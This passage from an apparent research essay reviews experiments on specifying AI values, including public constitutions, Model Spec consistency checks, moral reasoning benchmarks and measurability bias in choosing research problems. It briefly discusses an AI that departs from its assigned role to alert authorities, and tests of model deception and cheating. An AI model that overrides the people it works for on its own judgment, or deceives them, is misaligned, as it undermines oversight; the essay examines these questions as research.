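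This gives conceptual research a number that can go up, which ambitious research lacks according to premise 3. How much the number means depends mostly on the raters. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and others rated only some of them. According to Epoch AI, a model's score on this part is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Suppose the experts' ratings correlate with the true quality of arguments at 0.6 (an invented figure), and a model's ratings contain no information about quality beyond what they share with the experts' ratings. If the model reaches the ceiling of 0.85, its ratings then correlate with true quality at only 0.51 (0.85 × 0.6). Nobody can measure the real correlation between the experts' ratings and true quality. Agreement among raters is some evidence that it isn't very low, but people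 from the same intellectual circle may share blind spots, and other raters might have produced different results, according to the 2025 paper itself.

The rest of the index doesn't test whether a model's views are true. A slave trader with consistent beliefs would pass the consistency test. The index mostly rewards seeing what follows from an argument, which we need to do to work out any theory of value but which doesn't tell us which theory to choose. The team also has 130 questions about which approach to decision theory a model favors, but leaves them out of the index. In the 2009 survey, philosophers split 31% to 21% on Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle in decision theory, and nearly half favored neither answer.

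Skill at mathematics and coding doesn't seem to carry over to this work automatically. In the 2025 experiments, letting models reason at length before answering usually made little difference, though it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on problems with checkable answers.

### When repairs stop helping

A language model that can judge a single argument may still fail to improve a theory over many rounds of revision. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested this on 20 concepts, including friend, lie, consent and game, with a method philosophers have used since Plato. One copy of a model looks for a counterexample to a definition, another copy revises the definition, and the process repeats.

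Repairing definitions in response to counterexamples worked at first. When a game was defined as "an activity done for fun", a model answered with a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the match, and all five human raters accepted the counterexample. But in runs of 50 rounds that mixed models from three companies, accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds, even as the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Many repairs just added more exceptions. Letting models see the earlier rounds didn't help.

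Those scores came from an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which was more lenient than people. It accepted 60% of 60 counterexamples from early rounds, while the five people, all trained in philosophy or linguistics, accepted 32% on average. Agreement between pairs of people ranged from only 0.10 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between their majority verdict and the model's was 0.42. So people and models can detect some real difference between good and bad counterexamples, but their judgments are noisy even for everyday words.

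The loop in this experiment was fast and inexpensive, which are advantages according to premise 2, but it still stalled. People have done better over several centuries of proposing counterexamples to a theory of justice, as Drucker and Mahowald observe about philosophy in general. Drucker and Mahowald didn't test how people would do in 50 quick rounds, so we can't tell how much of the failure is due to the models and how much to the method. The models are also no longer the best available. But the result suggests a problem for value specification. If developers patch a definition of "harm" whenever someone finds an exception, they may end up with a long list that handles the known cases but works no better on new ones.

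### Knowing when an answer is final

The computer engineer Wei Dai thinks these difficulties stem from a deeper one. We can explain fairly well why proofs and experiments lead to truth, but we have no comparable explanation of how philosophy does, if it does. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he describes philosophy as a slow method that may work on any kind of problem, including those for which no other method exists. He calls it the opposite of mathematics, where a proof can end a debate, because perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument is enough to settle a philosophical question. He compares it to a computer that may revise its output indefinitely. Even if the computer eventually settles on the right answer, an observer can't tell whether the current output is final.

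Dai worries that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas could waste most of the future's potential, and that training an AI to imitate philosophers might not be enough to prevent this. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both. He thinks a machine could plausibly learn to evaluate ideas from examples, but that the other two abilities are harder to learn because philosophers have left too few examples of new ideas and we can't observe how their thinking changes. The Conceptual Reasoning Index so far scores only evaluation, though its team hopes to add a measure of how well models argue.

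One reader suggested that, even without a full theory, researchers could build many different models of philosophical reasoning, keep improving them, and check whether they still agree with one another and with people who have had plenty of time to think. An AI would then act only on answers that most of the models rated acceptable. Dai replied that all the models might fail on some class of problems that nobody had thought to test. His objection is hard to answer, but it applies to any test, including those for narrow alignment. Comparing the models would at least expose methods whose answers depend on small implementation details.

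Others expect AI to become good at philosophy more easily. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that philosophy could proceed quickly because it needs no contact with the physical world, that superintelligent AIs could devise clever ways of producing philosophically competent ones, and that a machine can probably copy whatever lets humans know things about philosophy. The argument about speed is the weakest, given how quickly the counterexample game stalled. The argument about copying is stronger, because people do seem to know some things in ethics, but copying might take an AI only as far as people have got. Speakers on Forethought's podcast asked whether we could recognize an AI that was better at philosophy than we are, since we'd have to judge work beyond our ability.

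In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why almost nobody else was working on the problem. One commenter defended something close to premise 3, arguing that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning and that good philosophy needs "feedback loops with reality", which someone might get from building a company or an institution. Dai asked which philosophical questions that would clarify, and the commenter answered that acting in the world had taught them more about their own values than reading had. Such experience plausibly helps with questions about what people want, how they behave under pressure and which institutions last, and many proposals about values depend on such facts. But running a company seems unlikely to help anyone choose between Quality and Addition.

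The same commenter doubted that there is any correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. Dai agreed that this was possible and wished more people would study it. Another reader thought it would make the work more urgent, because smarter AIs couldn't discover a correct method if none existed. People would have to decide which methods they endorse before handing those AIs the questions.

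## Experiments on what AI systems should value

Premise 3, that ambitious research has no tests and advances little, was easier to defend before 2023. Since then, AI companies have begun publishing the principles they want their models to act on. Researchers can experiment with these by asking the public to propose principles, searching the published text for contradictions, or training a model on it and seeing what changes. Nearly all of this work concerns value specification for existing chatbots, and very little addresses extrapolated volition.

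### Principles written by the public

Developers call a written list of principles for a model a constitution. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model judges draft answers against the list, and training makes the better-rated answers more likely. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on them. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that no chatbot could follow, which left 275 rules.

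The researchers sorted voters into two groups with different voting patterns and scored each rule by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it, so that a majority couldn't outvote everyone else. A rule supported by 95% of one group and 50% of the other would score 0.475. The cutoff was about 0.72, so a rule with 90% support in one group needed just over 80% in the other. They chose this cutoff because it yielded 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.

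Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's list of principles and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's. The two did equally well at language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they gave the models no rule for resolving conflicts between principles. The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model did, at every point from very conservative to very liberal, probably because the public had asked for impartiality and the model therefore declined to give an opinion more often. A model can thus follow people's chosen principles more closely while matching their opinions less, so a developer has to decide which of the two to measure.

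*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that a collective constitution still involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' support softens this, but it protects a minority only if its members are numerous enough and vote similarly enough to be identified as a group.

*Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with OpenAI's existing Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

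That 80% is hard to interpret because earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the model that did the ranking. The model might have agreed with people nearly as often without reading the Spec, and testing it without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the document. Participants also judged each answer in isolation, so someone who would allow erotica in one conversation wasn't asked to consider what the same rule would mean for children. OpenAI changed parts of the Spec in response but kept the final say. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), the company turned down proposals to allow erotica and custom political content because of the risks.

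The same participants had also written what they wanted from an answer and rated how much each point mattered. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 requests, into a way of scoring new answers. The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another called for Islamic context.

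In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. This is what we would expect if the scores reflect widely shared tastes but individuals still differ. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score isn't always better, since the crowd's criteria can conflict with safety or intellectual freedom.

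### Statements that opposing sides accept

Surveys record the disagreements people already have. Other researchers have tested whether a procedure can produce something that people who disagree will both endorse.

The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and puts forward the one predicted to win a vote. The members criticize this statement, and the model revises it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants in total, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the discussion than before.

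Acceptance is an incomplete measure of success here. Both sides could endorse "any change to the voting age should be fair to young people", but an AI couldn't act on it. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a false belief may get a clear and balanced statement of that belief.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* introduced a more ambitious method, moral graph elicitation, in 2024. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and identified each person's values, meaning what they thought was important to pay attention to. Participants then read short stories about someone who had moved from one of these values to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Their answers form a network in which the values that many people consider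 wiser rank highest. About 89% of participants thought the result was fair even if their own value didn't rank highest.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to extrapolated volition, because people judge which changes in a person's values are improvements. For the woman who might become a hermit or a nurse, it would show which life other people think had made her wiser. But the participants judged imagined changes that a language model described in a few sentences, and they might not agree about real ones. The participants were also American, and a procedure that satisfies Americans arguing about abortion might not satisfy people who think an AI shouldn't advise on it.

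People's endorsement also depends on how researchers present the question. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compares two automatic ways of writing a ten-principle constitution. The older method infers principles from people's choices between pairs of answers. The newer one also uses their reasons for those choices and their general statements of what they want from AI. The reasons matter because choices are ambiguous. When a user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!", one annotator preferred the longer of two polite requests for clarification, but explained that the shorter one sounded snarky.

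Of 51 people who read both constitutions, 41 personally preferred the newer one. Another 50 people rated individual principles without seeing either constitution as a whole. Their ratings showed no significant difference between the two sets except on fairness, where the older method's principles did slightly better. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. That is plausible, since people who read both in full could see that one left out safety and misinformation. It also means that a developer could get different answers from the same public depending on whether it polls people about single principles or whole constitutions. The people who read both constitutions were less decided when asked which one a diverse community could reasonably accept, with 25 choosing the newer one, 10 choosing the older, and 16 rating them equally.

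### Whether written principles determine behavior

Popular principles are of little use if they don't tell a model what to do. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to write more than 300,000 requests that each set two worthwhile values against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored how strongly each answer favored each value. The answers diverged substantially across most of the models on more than 70,000 requests.

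Five of the twelve were OpenAI models, which are supposed to follow the Model Spec. All five failed a check against the Spec in 0.7% of the cases where they behaved most alike, and in 9.7% of the cases where they differed most. Zhang and colleagues take such cases as signs of faults in the document, and the examples they read support this. Under the Spec, models should assume that users mean well and also withhold dangerous help, so for some research questions both helping and refusing seem to break a rule. In other cases the Spec isn't detailed enough. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defense, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but all the answers passed the check.

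Any two of the three AI models that did the checking agreed on only about 68% to 77% of answers. One approved a homeschooling plan that left out evolution and climate change, because the plan contained nothing false, while another rejected it as inaccurate because it left out well-established science. The document doesn't settle which model was right, so someone at OpenAI would have to decide.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that disagreement between models is only indirect evidence about a text. Models may disagree because of their training, and a contradiction will go unnoticed if every model resolves it the same way. The researchers split the Model Spec into 405 rules, grouped those on related subjects, and had a language model look for situations where no answer could satisfy two rules of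 equal rank. It reported 13 contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five, at a cost of about $11 each.

One contradiction in the Spec arises when a user asks a model to add comments to some code and return nothing else, and the code has a syntax error. Under the Spec, the model shouldn't change anything the user didn't ask it to change, but code should also run. OpenAI's developers welcomed the reports of contradictions and began discussing them. Checking for contradictions gives people who write specifications fast, inexpensive feedback before they train anything. But it finds only rules that can't both be followed, so a specification that required an AI to favor its developer in every dispute could still pass.

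If a specification is clear enough, developers can measure how well models follow it. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, a developer tells a model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, then leveled off, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. Some of the rise is unsurprising because OpenAI revised the Spec after training the older models. The conversations average fewer than three per clause and are simple everyday cases with no tricks, so the scores are little evidence of how models behave under pressure.

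In another OpenAI experiment, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small amount of practice in traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction into a model's ordinary training. Compared with a model that had the same amount of training without this practice, the new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of deception, cheating, harmful advice and similar failures. Practice in health conversations alone improved behavior in unrelated subjects, and the model was harder to push into bad behavior with hostile prompts. The researchers say these traits don't settle which values AI should have. They chose traits that few people would object to, so the experiment doesn't show how well training would instill disputed values.

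These are among the clearest signs of progress in value specification, but part of that progress is in narrow research, because a model that follows the Model Spec is following a long set of instructions from its developer. Guo and Wolfe's score would rise in the same way if the Spec contained bad values and the model followed them well. Ambitious researchers do gain a way to test a specification in practice, and they can learn much more from that than from an essay.

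### Scoring moral reasoning

No document can anticipate every case, so developers also want models that reason well about the cases it leaves out. MoReBench, a benchmark that Chiu and colleagues released in 2025, tests this with 1,000 moral scenarios. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for judging responses, such as naming a particular person the decision would hurt, weighing one duty against another, or avoiding a dangerous recommendation. Responses that reach opposite conclusions can both score well if they take the right things into account. Scores on mathematics, coding and science tests didn't predict how well a model would do on MoReBench, and larger models weren't reliably better.

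This lets researchers catch a model that overlooks something important. It is less informative about how much each consideration should count, which is often what people disagree about. A model could mention the patient's privacy and the danger to the patient's partner, earn credit for both, and then weigh them badly.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, distinguish the ability to match what people value from the ability to apply a moral principle to reach a justified judgment. They think most benchmarks measure the first and present it as the second. For their own test, they took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on the main theories of ethics. They gave a model either the premises or the conclusion and asked it to supply the other.

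The score, F1, combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that it finds). Twelve models scored only 0.39 to 0.51 out of 1. When the researchers read one model's reasoning, they found that it was losing points for reasons unrelated to ethics. Models often listed several possible conclusions when the answer key had one. If a model lists four conclusions and one is right, precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and F1 is only 0.4. Sometimes a model split a two-part conclusion into two correct halves and received no credit.

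So Kierans and colleagues changed the instructions and tested five newer models. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to look for raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. The average across models rose from 0.51 to 0.58 when all of them got the same improved instructions. All five scored between 0.65 and 0.68 under whichever instructions worked best for each, though this range is biased upward because the researchers chose the best condition after seeing the results. Still, much of the apparent weakness in moral reasoning came from a mismatch between how the models answered and how the test was marked.

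Removing the passage that contained the argument barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them, probably because the models already knew these famous arguments. The test may therefore measure memory as much as reasoning, which makes the higher scores less impressive. Nobody has given the test to human experts, so we don't know what a good score would be. The AI that marked the answers also agreed only moderately with a human marker. The Conceptual Reasoning Index avoids some of these problems by having people rate arguments directly.

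The follow-up is a good example of feedback on a test. The researchers found a disappointing score, traced it to causes they could check, and learned that the test had partly measured the wrong thing. Ambitious alignment researchers will need many rounds of this before they can use a moral reasoning score to guide their work the way programmers use bug counts.

### Following moral change over time

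An AI that perfectly matched the values of 2026 might be badly out of date by 2076. Qiu and colleagues released ProgressGym in 2024 to try to make this problem testable. They gathered texts from nine centuries, starting with the thirteenth, and trained 18 language models to write and answer like people of those periods. Researchers can run a proposed alignment method through the centuries in order and score it on three tasks: keeping up as values change, predicting the next change from earlier ones, and coping with the AI's own influence on people's values.

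The last task is important because ordinary surveys can't address it. If millions of people ask a chatbot for moral advice, later surveys will partly record the chatbot's opinions. Qiu and other colleagues returned to this problem in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). In records of real conversations, they found that users expressed a narrower range of ideas after new versions of GPT were released. This is consistent with AI and its users reinforcing each other's views, though other things also changed with each release.

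ProgressGym lets researchers compare methods on the same history, but it shares two weaknesses with the historical test on the Bristol merchant. Later ideas can leak in, because researchers made its models by training modern ones further on old books. The score rewards a method for matching how values changed, whether or not the change was an improvement. The surviving books also come mostly from the small part of the population that could write.

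More recent work has mostly proposed ways to build change into the constitution. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) contrasts fixed rules, which are predictable but can fail in unforeseen situations, with judgment, which can adapt. In principle, a model that relies on judgment should cope better as norms change. But developers may get less feedback on such a model, because it is much harder to check whether a model judged well than whether it followed a rule.

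*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and revising the document as people test it. A rule against sexual harassment might be settled, while one on political satire might be contested. This would record disagreement that most of the methods above average away. It could also make later tests more informative. If provisions marked as settled changed as often as those marked as contested, the people who marked them would learn that they couldn't tell the difference.

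### AI character as a middle ground

Besides obedience and ultimate values, research can target a model's stable dispositions, such as how honest, cooperative or obedient it is and in what circumstances. MacAskill and Davidson argue for this work in *The importance of AI character* (2026), which the research group Forethought also published as *AI character is a big deal*. In one of the essay's examples, an AI that manages a company's deliveries notices that someone in a doomsday cult is ordering laboratory equipment and DNA. The AI could do nothing, because intervening isn't its job, or it could alert the authorities. A developer has to choose one of these dispositions, or leave the choice to chance, long before anyone settles what humanity should do with the far future.

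MacAskill and Davidson expect AIs to take part in nearly all important decisions. They recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false and didn't report it, though protocol required him to. If AIs hold posts like his, their characters could matter as much as his did. The main objection they consider is that competition between companies and the wishes of users will determine how AIs behave, whatever anyone writes in a constitution. They reply that these pressures constrain AI behavior only loosely, especially in rare emergencies that no customer thinks about when choosing a chatbot, and that early choices can shape what the public later expects.

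They also propose "compromise alignment", in which the people and governments with real power agree in advance on how AIs will behave and can verify it. Negotiators can reject a proposed agreement, which gives this target a form of feedback that ideal values lack.

The essay is almost entirely about importance. MacAskill and Davidson say they haven't discussed neglectedness or tractability, but think these would, if anything, strengthen the case. That may be right, but they give no argument for it. Under premise 4, great importance can't make up for research that changes nothing. One critic made a similar complaint, arguing that a model's training tasks affect its behavior far more than the company's published document does. Another objection is that if people keep control of increasingly capable AI, they will be in a better position to settle such questions later.

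Experiments can help with the first complaint. Huang and colleagues changed only the constitution, and people found the resulting models about equally helpful, though the models handled some controversial questions differently. Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each of their two constitutions and tested each version with 100 requests designed to provoke harm. By the researchers' own coding, 37% of responses under the older constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% under the newer one. Together with the results on beneficial traits, this is decent evidence that developers can shape character on purpose. But it concerns small or early models, or traits that nobody disputes, and gives little indication of whether the effect would last through the much heavier training that companies now use. It also doesn't show what an AI in Petrov's position ought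 to do.

### What people endorse and what is right

Most of these experiments measure what people say, choose or accept. A long-standing objection, usually traced to David Hume, is that no collection of such facts can establish what ought to happen. The share of Americans who told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. An AI constitution written by the public in 1958, even with careful sampling and a high threshold for agreement, might well have included an instruction to discourage such marriages, and nothing in the data would have shown that this was a mistake.

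Defenders of the experiments can reply that research doesn't have to identify the right values to be useful, because it can rule out some of the wrong proposals. This is true, but some proposals are easier to rule out than others. If two rules contradict each other, no one can follow both, whatever theory of ethics they hold. If a procedure gives different results when researchers show people whole lists of principles instead of single ones, its designers need to explain why one presentation is better. And many proposals include predictions that an experiment can refute whatever we think about morality, such as that people will accept a compromise or that a model trained to be honest in medicine will be honest elsewhere.

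Ruling out proposals because people reject them is riskier. By that test, Americans in 1958 would have ruled out a principle that nearly all Americans now accept. Rejection is better evidence when people give reasons that others can examine, or when the proposal would harm the people who reject it.

The objection also assumes that value specification aims at moral truth. Gabriel has argued that the task is instead to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could widely accept as fair. On that view, acceptance is part of what counts as success, so a procedure that people on both sides of the abortion debate consider fair has partly succeeded. This makes more of value specification testable, but not all of it, because someone still has to decide which people to include, how well informed they should be, and whether future generations or animals have a claim when they can't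 vote.

Researchers can now get feedback on several steps in writing a specification. They can find out which principles a group prefers, whether opponents accept a compromise, whether the rules conflict, and whether a model trained on them behaves differently. Feedback on moral reasoning is weaker, because the tests reward considering the right things and nobody has a good way to score how well those things are weighed. History provides a few test cases for methods of following moral change, but no separate standard for deciding which changes were improvements.

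If two constitutions are both consistent, popular and easy for a model to follow, a developer still has no experiment to show which contains the better values. Premise 3 is most plausible about that choice, and about what people would want after far more reflection than any participant in these studies has had. It is false of value specification as a whole. Researchers who want to work on values and get regular results can do so by designing constitutions, but that work does little to answer the questions that made ambitious research seem important.

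## Measurability bias in the choice of research problems

Researchers who write constitutions for AI models or train them to lie less can watch their results improve from month to month. According to premise 4, they should also ask how much depends on those results before giving the work priority. The main objection is that people often don't ask this, and may choose a problem because they can see progress on it, even if another problem matters more.

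Habit or vanity might lead a researcher to neglect the best problems, but a field can also neglect them when everyone in it is rational and well informed. Economists have a simple model of how this happens.

### How one decent project can end a search

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) models a group of researchers choosing among projects. They know how common good projects are, but not which ones are good. In each of two rounds, every researcher picks one project. After the first round, everyone learns the value of every project that somebody picked. Several researchers can pick the same project, and each gets its full value.

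Suppose there are five researchers and five projects. Each project has a 60% chance of being worth 0, a 20% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. If the researchers start with no other information, each tries a different project and expects (0.2 × 5) + (0.2 × 10) = 3 in the first round. The chance that at least one project is worth 10 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In the second round everyone switches to the best project they found, which is worth 7.97 on average, so each researcher expects 10.97 in total.

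Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project is worth 5. A researcher who picks it in both rounds gets 10. One who first tries an unknown project expects a total of 9, with 3 in the first round and 6 in the second, because there is a 20% chance of finding a project worth 10 and the 5 is still there if the search fails. So nobody explores. Each of the five researchers gets a total of 10 over the two rounds, and none finds a project worth 10. On average, they do worse than they would have done without the information about the first project, even though it was accurate.

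| What the group knows | What the researchers do | Average total for each | Chance of finding a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Try all five projects | 10.97 | 67% |
| One project is worth 0 | Try the other four | 10.30 | 59% |
| One project is worth 5 | All pick it twice | 10.00 | 0% |
| One project is worth 5 | Four explore and one picks it | 11.35 | 59% |

The group even does better after learning that a project is worthless than after learning that one is decent. Knowing about the decent project isn't harmful in itself, since a group that knew about it and still explored would do best of all, as the last row shows. But most of the benefit of exploring goes to other people. A lone explorer loses 1 on average, while each of the other four gains 1 by copying whatever the explorer finds. The group's total would rise from 50 to 53, but no one has a selfish reason to volunteer.

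The information does harm only in a narrow range, when the known project is worth between 4 and about 5.63. Below that range researchers explore anyway, and above it the group does better with the information than without it. At a value of 6, for example, each researcher gets 12 by picking the known project twice, compared with 11.42 in a group that starts with no information. Even then, the group's total would rise by 1.2 if one researcher volunteered to explore. For a group of five, settling for the known project is the best policy only when it is worth more than about 6.67.

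In alignment, the decent project might be a method that reliably makes models more honest on today's tasks, and the unknown ones might be ideas about how to specify values. Premise 4 can still hold, because the marginal value of one more researcher, properly counted, includes what everyone else learns from their work. The problem the model describes arises when people apply the premise but count only their own results.

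### What people did in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 120 people, mostly students, who played for money in groups of five. The players looked for gems behind five mountains, with the same odds as in the example above. In some games everyone could see one of the gems at the start.

Groups that saw a middling gem earned 5% less than groups that saw nothing, and they explored 45% of the hidden mountains, compared with 83%. In games with a top gem, the groups that saw nothing found it every time, while those that saw a middling gem found it 46% of the time. After adjusting for differences between sessions, the estimated drop was 56 percentage points.

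The groups that saw the middling gem gained about 4.8 in the first round relative to the groups that saw nothing, in the same units as the gems' values, and then lost about 8.0 in the second. Someone who evaluated them halfway through would have concluded that the information was helping.

The effect was weaker than the model predicts for purely selfish players, who would not have explored at all. Players who were more willing to take risks were also more willing to pass up the known gem. A field with enough risk-takers, or enough people who care about the group's total, can therefore partly avoid the effect.

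Competition also helped. In another version of the experiment, where only the first three people to pick a mountain got paid, seeing a middling gem no longer reduced earnings, though groups still explored less. When only the first person got paid, the information made no difference, because players had to spread out anyway. Alignment is somewhere between these cases. Everyone benefits from a method that makes AI safer, whoever finds it, but credit for the discovery is scarce. As narrow research gets more crowded, newcomers should find it harder to stand out, which gives some of them a reason to try something else.

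### Middling genes and late discoveries

The same study looks for the streetlight effect in the search for genes that cause human diseases. One of its examples is Tangier disease, a rare condition that leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol. In 1982 scientists found a moderately strong link to a gene called APOA1, which drew attention away from other candidates. They didn't identify the real cause, a gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak links. Scientists kept searching widely and found its cause in 1991, eight years before that of Tangier disease, although the two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

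To test whether this pattern is general, Hoelzemann and colleagues used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They called a link middling if it scored between the 60th and 90th percentiles and a breakthrough if it scored higher. They then compared diseases whose best lead before 2000 was middling with diseases whose best lead was weak. In the paper's introduction, they describe 3,864 diseases and report that breakthroughs were 16 percentage points less likely after a middling lead. In the main analysis, they start from 5,519 diseases and find a difference of 11 points. They get the larger figure only when they restrict the sample to diseases with more than 25 publications.

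The evidence that a middling lead narrows the search is fairly strong. The number of new genes that scientists examined per paper fell by about a quarter after the first middling discovery, and it hadn't been falling before. It also fell for diseases closely related to one with a known major gene, where scientists had good reason to expect a better lead.

It is less certain that the narrower search caused scientists to miss breakthroughs. Some diseases may have no major gene, so a middling one is the best anyone could find. Among diseases with a major gene found by 2019, scientists took only about nine months longer to find it when they had a middling early lead, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main result also nearly disappears if the early period ends in 1995 instead of 2000.

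Hoelzemann and colleagues tried to get closer to cause and effect by looking at genes that humans share with mice. Scientists tend to study these genes first because the experiments are cheaper, and it is largely luck whether they turn out to be middling ones for a given disease. Diseases with more middling genes in this group had fewer breakthroughs. But the estimated effect, 60 percentage points, is hard to interpret because the comparison group includes diseases for which scientists had already found the major gene.

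### Research with slow results

Scientists may also avoid a problem because they would have to wait too long for an answer. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines this in cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. To show that a drug extends life, a company usually has to follow patients until enough of them have died, so trials take longer when patients are expected to live longer. A private company paid for a 3-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the US government paid for an 18-year trial for an early stage of the disease.

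About 10% of patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body survived for five years, compared with about 70% of those whose cancer was still in one place. There were nearly 12,000 trials for the first group and just over 6,000 for the second. Only about 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer.

These numbers don't show that anyone made a mistake. Early cancers might be harder to treat with drugs, or patients who have them might want the drugs less. Even if the delay does discourage research, a benevolent planner would also prefer a treatment that arrives in 3 years to an equally good one that arrives in 18. Budish and colleagues therefore needed two further tests.

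Their first test used leukemias and other blood cancers. Doctors can tell whether a leukemia drug is working by counting blood cells, and US regulators accept such measures in place of survival. Blood cancers with longer expected survival didn't have fewer trials. For patients who were likely to die soon, where these measures save little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers, which suggests that they aren't simply easier to study. So a lack of scientific opportunity probably doesn't explain the shortage of trials for early cancers.

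Their second test compared public and private money. Both went more often to trials with quick results, but the tendency was significantly stronger for private money. Budish and colleagues interpret the difference as a distortion, since public funders have less reason to hurry than companies. They estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost around 890,000 years of life because of the long wait for results.

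Part of the distortion comes from patents. A company usually files for a patent when it invents a drug, so each year of trials uses up a year of protection. Alignment researchers don't have that problem, and the study can't separate the effect of patents from that of ordinary impatience. But it shows that slow feedback can cause a shortage of research even when good opportunities exist. It also suggests a remedy: finding an early measure that tracks the distant outcome. Blood counts were useful because doctors had good evidence that they tracked survival. For most questions about long-run values, nobody yet has a measure with that kind of support.

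### Paying for what people can measure

Suppose a school pays teachers more when their students get higher test scores. Teachers may work harder, but they may also spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't cover. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses this example to introduce a general model of jobs with several tasks.

In the version of the model most relevant here, a worker cares only about their total effort, not how they divide it among tasks. Any reward for one task then pulls effort away from the others. If an employer can measure one task well and another hardly at all, the best policy may be to pay a fixed wage, even though the worker would respond strongly to a bonus.

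A researcher might spend 20 hours a week improving a model's score on a test of honesty and 20 hours checking whether the test measures honesty. A bonus for higher scores might persuade them to work 50 hours, with 45 on the score and 5 on the checking. They would produce higher scores but know much less about whether those scores reflect honesty. This kind of measurability bias occurs entirely within narrow research, and it makes the tests that premise 1 relies on less valid.

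Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting up the job, so that one person does the easily measured tasks and is rewarded for results, while another does the rest for a fixed wage. In alignment, this is a reason not to hold everyone to the same standard of visible progress. It doesn't show how many people should be in each job, and a fixed wage works only if people do the unmeasured work well without being paid for its results. That may be reasonable to assume of researchers who chose the field because they were worried about AI, but the assumption is harder to rely on if nobody can tell good ambitious work from bad.

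### Wentworth's charge against alignment research

These studies show that measurability bias is possible. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth accuses most alignment researchers of it, saying they work on easy problems instead of plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival.

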